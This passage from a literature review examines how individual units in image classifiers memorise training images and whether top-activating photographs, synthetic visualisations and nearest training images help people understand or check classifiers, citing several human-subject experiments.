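The best evidence that these units respond to memorised images comes from a separate memorisation score for self-supervised networks, which compares a network trained with an image to one trained without it. The units with the highest UnitMem tended to have highly memorised images as their top images. In one network's last layer, the most memorised of these images was the top image for five of the highest-scoring units. This connects the units to images that affected the network as a whole. However, an unusual image may also activate unusual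 units in a network that never trained on it, so it would help to compute UnitMem on held-out photographs too.

In another test, they trained a single unit on one image for up to 1,000 rounds to make it memorise that image. The reported value rose from 0.754 to 0.826 for a unit that already had a high score, and from 0 to 0.011 for a silent unit. The second result is hard to interpret as a UnitMem score, since a unit that fires on only one image should score 1 however weakly it fires. Based on the appendix, the values may be activations instead. Either way, the test shows that training on an image can strengthen a unit's response to it, but not that strong responses generally arise this way.

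Another way to check for memorisation is to train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one image can affect the finished network by capping the size of each image's gradient and adding random noise. Wang and colleagues trained a vision transformer without this protection, then with the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ set to 20 and to 8 (lower is stricter). The average UnitMem fell as protection increased, but some units still scored high. If no single image had much influence, those units probably responded to rare patterns rather than to single images. But even at $\varepsilon = 8$, the guarantee allows one image to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost 3,000, so it does not rule out memorisation.

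Wang and colleagues also removed units and measured how well a simple classifier could sort new CIFAR-10 photographs using the remaining ones. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 49.2% without the highest-scoring 10% of units, to 56.8% without a random 10%, and to 62.6% without the lowest-scoring 10%. They take this as confirmation that memorisation helps with new images. But a unit that recognised only one training image would be of little use for sorting new ones, so it seems at least as likely that many high-scoring units are selective detectors that respond to new photographs too.

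### Switching off the units behind an answer

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether predictions depend on particular units, and did so in ordinary classifiers. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label and trained a ResNet-9 until it reproduced nearly all of those labels. For a given image, they used gradients to find the channel whose removal would most increase the loss on that image while keeping the average loss on other training images low. They set that channel to zero and repeated the search until the network's prediction for the image changed.

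On average, this took 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. These channels were scattered over many layers, whereas earlier work had placed memorisation in the last few. Mislabelled and correctly labelled images depended on much the same layers. In another test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels.

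A few units can therefore be necessary for a memorised answer without being specific to that image. There were 5,000 mislabelled images, while the ResNet-9 that Wang and colleagues used has only 1,120 channels. Unless Maini and colleagues' version was several times wider, many images must have shared channels. Few removals may also have been needed because the wrong label won by a narrow margin. Maini and colleagues add that removing the channels harmed other images less when the target was mislabelled, but this could be because they removed only a third as many channels in those cases.

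They then trained networks with example-tied dropout, which forces memories into chosen units. Ordinary dropout switches off random units at each training step. Example-tied dropout keeps a fixed share of each layer's units always on and gives each training image its own small set of extra units, which are off for most other images. After training, all the extra units are switched off.

| Dataset | Mislabelled images given their wrong label | Correctly labelled training images | Test images |
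|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The arrows show accuracy before and after switching off the extra units. The CIFAR-10 network then stopped giving the dataset's label for some images counted as correctly labelled, most of which were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. This is strong evidence that units can store memories of particular images, because switching them off removed the memorised answers and hardly anything else. The list of assignments also identifies which images trained each extra unit. These links were built into the design, so they do not show that an ordinary network would separate its memories so neatly. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar design to language models.

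In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) extended both methods to correctly labelled but rare images. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, only 1% of which showed blond men. Changing the model's answer required removing fewer units for photographs of blond men than for other photographs. With example-tied dropout, switching off the extra units raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from about 45% to about 80%. Memorising individual blond men apparently took the place of learning that men can be blond, which is an exception to the idea that memorising rare images helps with similar ones.

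### Whether memories have a fixed place

Image generators allow a stricter test than classifiers because they sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, gave generators the beginnings of training images and counted how many they reproduced. In one model, halving the weights of the 10% of units with the highest UnitMem cut the number from 672 to 110, with only a small loss of image quality. In another, a similar change cut it from 75 to 26 but damaged quality much more. High-scoring units matter for copying, but exact copying may be so fragile that weakening a random 10% of units might also disrupt it.

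Studies of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, disagree about whether memorisation can be localised. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) traces memorised pictures to a few components that contain 61% of the memorisation neurons found by an earlier method. *Finding DoRI* (2025) calls such localisation an illusion, because different inputs can produce the same memorised picture through very different activations. If so, the units that matter for one input may not matter for another.

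In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 classifiers from different starting weights on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on the training images but confidently made conflicting predictions on new ones. They had memorised the same labels in different ways, so a unit tied to the lobster-costume photograph in one network may have no counterpart in another. Attri and Guth did not examine single units. Showing that the photograph created such a unit would still require retraining the network without that photograph.

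## Whether dataset examples help people understand a classifier

A list of images explains a detector only if the people who look at it correctly understand what the detector responds to. Achtibat and colleagues misread the top images for one of their own channels, and other people presumably make similar mistakes without noticing. Several groups have therefore run controlled experiments in which people study some images and then predict something about the network. Most of these experiments test whether people can predict what makes a detector fire, and a few test whether they can predict if a classifier's answer is right.

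### Predicting which photograph activates a detector

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared top-activating photographs with synthetic feature visualisations as ways of explaining channels in GoogLeNet. To make a synthetic image, a computer starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the channel's activation, with extra rules to make the result look less like noise. In principle, a synthetic image could show a floppy ear without the rest of the dog, whereas in photographs the two nearly always appear together.

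In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as examples, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance with no examples.

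A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of examples. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. With nine images from each extreme of activation, the figures were 91% and 72%. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't.

The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, which the network had not trained on. The result is good evidence that top-activating images show what a detector responds to, but it isn't evidence about training images in particular. The test was also easy because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. One of them probably resembled the nine strong examples in several ways, and a participant needed to notice only one similarity.

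People can do better than chance with almost no information about what activates the detector. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, while keeping the weakly activating ones. Accuracy was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants). Participants could rule out the photograph that looked like the weak examples without knowing what the detector detects.

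### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test with more than 1,900 people on 767 units from nine networks. The largest network had 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, and some networks had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. Participants scored around 80% with photographs for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Photographs worked better than synthetic images for every network.

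Small differences between the networks are hard to interpret. People scored 83% with the ResNet-50 and 80% with the vision transformer, but Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses after subtracting people's scores with uninformative examples.

Zimmermann and colleagues got a more important result from a harder version of the test, which they ran on two ResNet-50s. They kept the same top-activating examples but chose less extreme test photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate the unit more than 99% of the dataset does. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further when the test photographs came from the 95th or 85th percentile. The units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder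 version.

One possible explanation is that photographs that activate a unit less strongly do so for a different reason, as when a unit fires most on cats and somewhat less on cars. Zimmermann and colleagues thought this unlikely because each unit's activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak. But a smooth curve doesn't rule it out, because if cats produced activations from 6 to 10 and cars from 4 to 8, the two groups could merge into one. Whatever the reason, people who had seen only the top images couldn't predict the unit's behaviour on images well below the top. Examples from the whole range of activations might help, but these experiments did not test that.

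### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

Someone might recognise the kind of photograph that activates a detector without knowing which part of it matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies of each, with a grey or coloured square covering part of the image. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, so guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

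Five groups of 50 people each saw different examples beforehand:

| Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Top-activating photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 68% |

The photographs in this experiment came from the training set, although the researchers chose them by activation. They improved participants' scores by only six or seven percentage points. A simple rule that ignores the channel and picks the copy where the main object is easier to see scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants.

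This is a more relevant test than choosing between two unrelated photographs, because anyone who knows that a channel detects floppy ears should expect its activation to drop when a square covers the ears. The low scores suggest that much of the success in the earlier experiment came from general resemblance. However, the test may understate what people learned, because the fixed-size square could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and in some trials the two activations were not very different. People tended to do better when the difference was larger.

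### Synthetic images that mislead

Synthetic images can also show something the detector doesn't respond to in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built such a case on purpose by adding a few units to GoogLeNet, including a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. One of the new units fires on feathers in photographs, but a synthetic image made for it shows a doughnut. With a small change, the image shows the Mona Lisa instead. When they used this method on every unit in the last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used another method to make the synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

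Few people would tamper with a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet. They generated a synthetic image for each class and compared the activations it produced with those from photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for cat photographs were about as different from those for a synthetic cat as from those for photographs of other things, such as flowers or pizzas. The network apparently processed the synthetic cat differently from real cats but still produced a high "cat" logit. This is a good reason to distrust synthetic images for classes. Synthetic images for hidden detectors, such as those for floppy ears, might be more faithful, but the check did not cover them.

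Top-activating photographs avoid some of these problems. A photograph is the kind of input the network normally receives, and the photographs that most activate the doctored feather unit would still show feathers. But Geirhos and colleagues note that someone with access to a network can manipulate its top photographs too. They also proved that knowing where a detector's activation is highest and lowest barely helps predict its activation on other images, unless one already knows a lot about the detector. Photographs show the detector's activation on a few more images, but nearly all of those activations are at the extremes. The harder version of the 2023 test shows that this limitation matters in practice.

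### Pointing to what a detector responds to

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with a test that people can't pass by elimination. They used sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers to find directions in the last layer that should each have one meaning. For each direction, participants saw nine top-activating photographs with heatmaps and one synthetic image, then clicked where they thought the direction was active in a new photograph. A score of 50 means a click at a point of average activation.

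The study included 377 participants, some of whom described detectors in words instead of clicking. The median click score was 86 for a standard transformer trained with labels and 71 to 80 for four general-purpose models of about the same size. Models whose detectors fired in small areas of the picture scored higher. People's confidence did not reliably indicate their understanding. Participants gave their highest confidence ratings to the detectors of DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, but had their lowest click scores on them.

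These scores suggest that people can often locate what a detector responds to, at least when they are shown heatmaps. The scores may somewhat overstate this ability, because someone who always clicked on the main object could probably score above 50. Participants also saw the photographs, heatmaps and synthetic image together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

For each of 559 photographs, Colin and colleagues picked as detectors the three directions that contributed most to the model's prediction, measured by activation times gradient. One direction, for example, was the most important for "mud turtle". But participants only had to say where or on what a detector fires, not which class it supports or by how much.

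### Judging whether a classifier is right

Dataset examples can also help people decide whether to believe a classifier's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. About half judged photographs from all of ImageNet, and the rest judged only photographs of dogs, from 120 breeds. Some participants also saw a heatmap. Others also saw the three training images of the predicted class whose activations in the last convolutional layer were closest to the photograph's.

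A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

| Aid, in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
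| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%, but two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would score about 67%. By that standard, the results for ImageNet are modest and those for dogs are poor. Nguyen and colleagues also showed every participant, including those with no other aid, a definition of the predicted class and three randomly chosen training images of it. The last row therefore measures the benefit of adding three similar images to three random ones. The difference might have been larger if the participants with no other aid had seen no examples.

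Showing people the nearest images helps when the classes look different. In one case, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three nearest lorikeet images showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. People could therefore see that the label was wrong, whereas a heatmap would only have highlighted the bird.

Dog breeds are harder for lay people because many breeds look alike, while dogs of the same breed can look quite different. Most people also know much less about breeds than about everyday objects, which make up around half of ImageNet's classes. If the classifier mistakes one breed for a similar one, the nearest images of the wrong breed may look almost identical to the dog in the photograph, so a lay person will tend to accept the label. Someone who knew which details separate the two breeds might use the same images to reject the label.

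The result for dogs looks better without the adversarial images. Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs, where most of the classifier's labels are right. People shown nearest images reached 82.9% on dogs, compared with 81.1% for a rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence. The groups shown heatmaps or only a confidence score did worse than the rule. The result probably reverses because explanations generally made people more willing to accept a label, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong but can raise it when most are correct, even if people notice no more mistakes.

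In a follow-up on ImageNet, six machine learning researchers who saw nearest images scored 76.7%, and five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 68.0%. The groups are too small to support a strong conclusion, but lay people also scored higher with nearest images.

### Choosing more typical training images

The most similar training images may not be the most useful to show. Ford and Keane (2025) tested this in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, with 98 people and a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script the participants were not expected to know. Each participant judged 36 of the classifier's answers, half of them wrong, with three training images of the predicted digit as a guide.

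One group saw the training images whose activations, multiplied by the network's connecting weights, were most similar to those of the test digit. These images resembled the test digit in what the detectors contributed to the class, not just in which detectors fired. The other group saw images that were close to a typical example of the predicted digit in the regions that mattered most to the classifier.

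With typical images, participants judged the classifier's answers correctly 70% of the time and incorrectly 17% of the time, compared with 65% and 21% with similar images. The remaining judgments were presumably neutral ratings. Participants were also about three seconds faster with typical images, but did not rate them as more helpful or trust the system more.

This makes sense because a digit that the classifier has mistaken for a 4 will often resemble the untidiest 4s in the training set. Clear 4s make the mistake easier to see, even though they may have had little to do with it, so the images that best help someone check an answer may not be the ones that explain it. Researchers count it as a fault when attribution methods return much the same images for every test image of a class, but here a fairly standard set of examples helped people more.

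Of the methods in these experiments, matching images on activation multiplied by connecting weight came closest to showing people a detector's link to a class. But it combined all the detectors, and participants never learned which detector the images had in common.

### What nobody appears to have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people understand an image classifier better after seeing training images chosen by their influence on it, or after seeing the images behind a detector's link to a class. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports interviews with machine learning practitioners in high-risk fields, who responded positively to learning about a model through its training data. But their approval doesn't show that they would understand the model better, since Ford and Keane's results show that people's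 opinion of an explanation can stay the same while their accuracy improves.

Recent studies of single detectors still use top-activating images. *FaCT* (2025) describes a survey that showed people the top ten images for each concept, with or without the relevant regions highlighted, and received 38 complete responses. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people initially took part in a test that used five top images per detector. They needed 25 minutes on average for only two detectors, which may be one reason such experiments are rare.

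An experiment on a detector's link to a class could borrow a design from *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). In that design, people study five images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predict its answers on seven new images. For the floppy-ear detector, one group could see the training images that most influenced the detector's contribution to "Labrador retriever". Other groups could see the detector's top-activating images, random images of Labradors, or nothing. Everyone would then predict how much the Labrador logit falls when the experimenter switches the detector off.

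The influential images might well do worse on this test, because some of them may look irrelevant, such as the handbag photograph that trained the detector not to fire on brown leather, or the dog photographs that helped Koh and Liang's classifier recognise a fish. Influential images are meant to explain where a detector came from, so in a fairer test people would also predict how the detector would change if the network were retrained without certain photographs.
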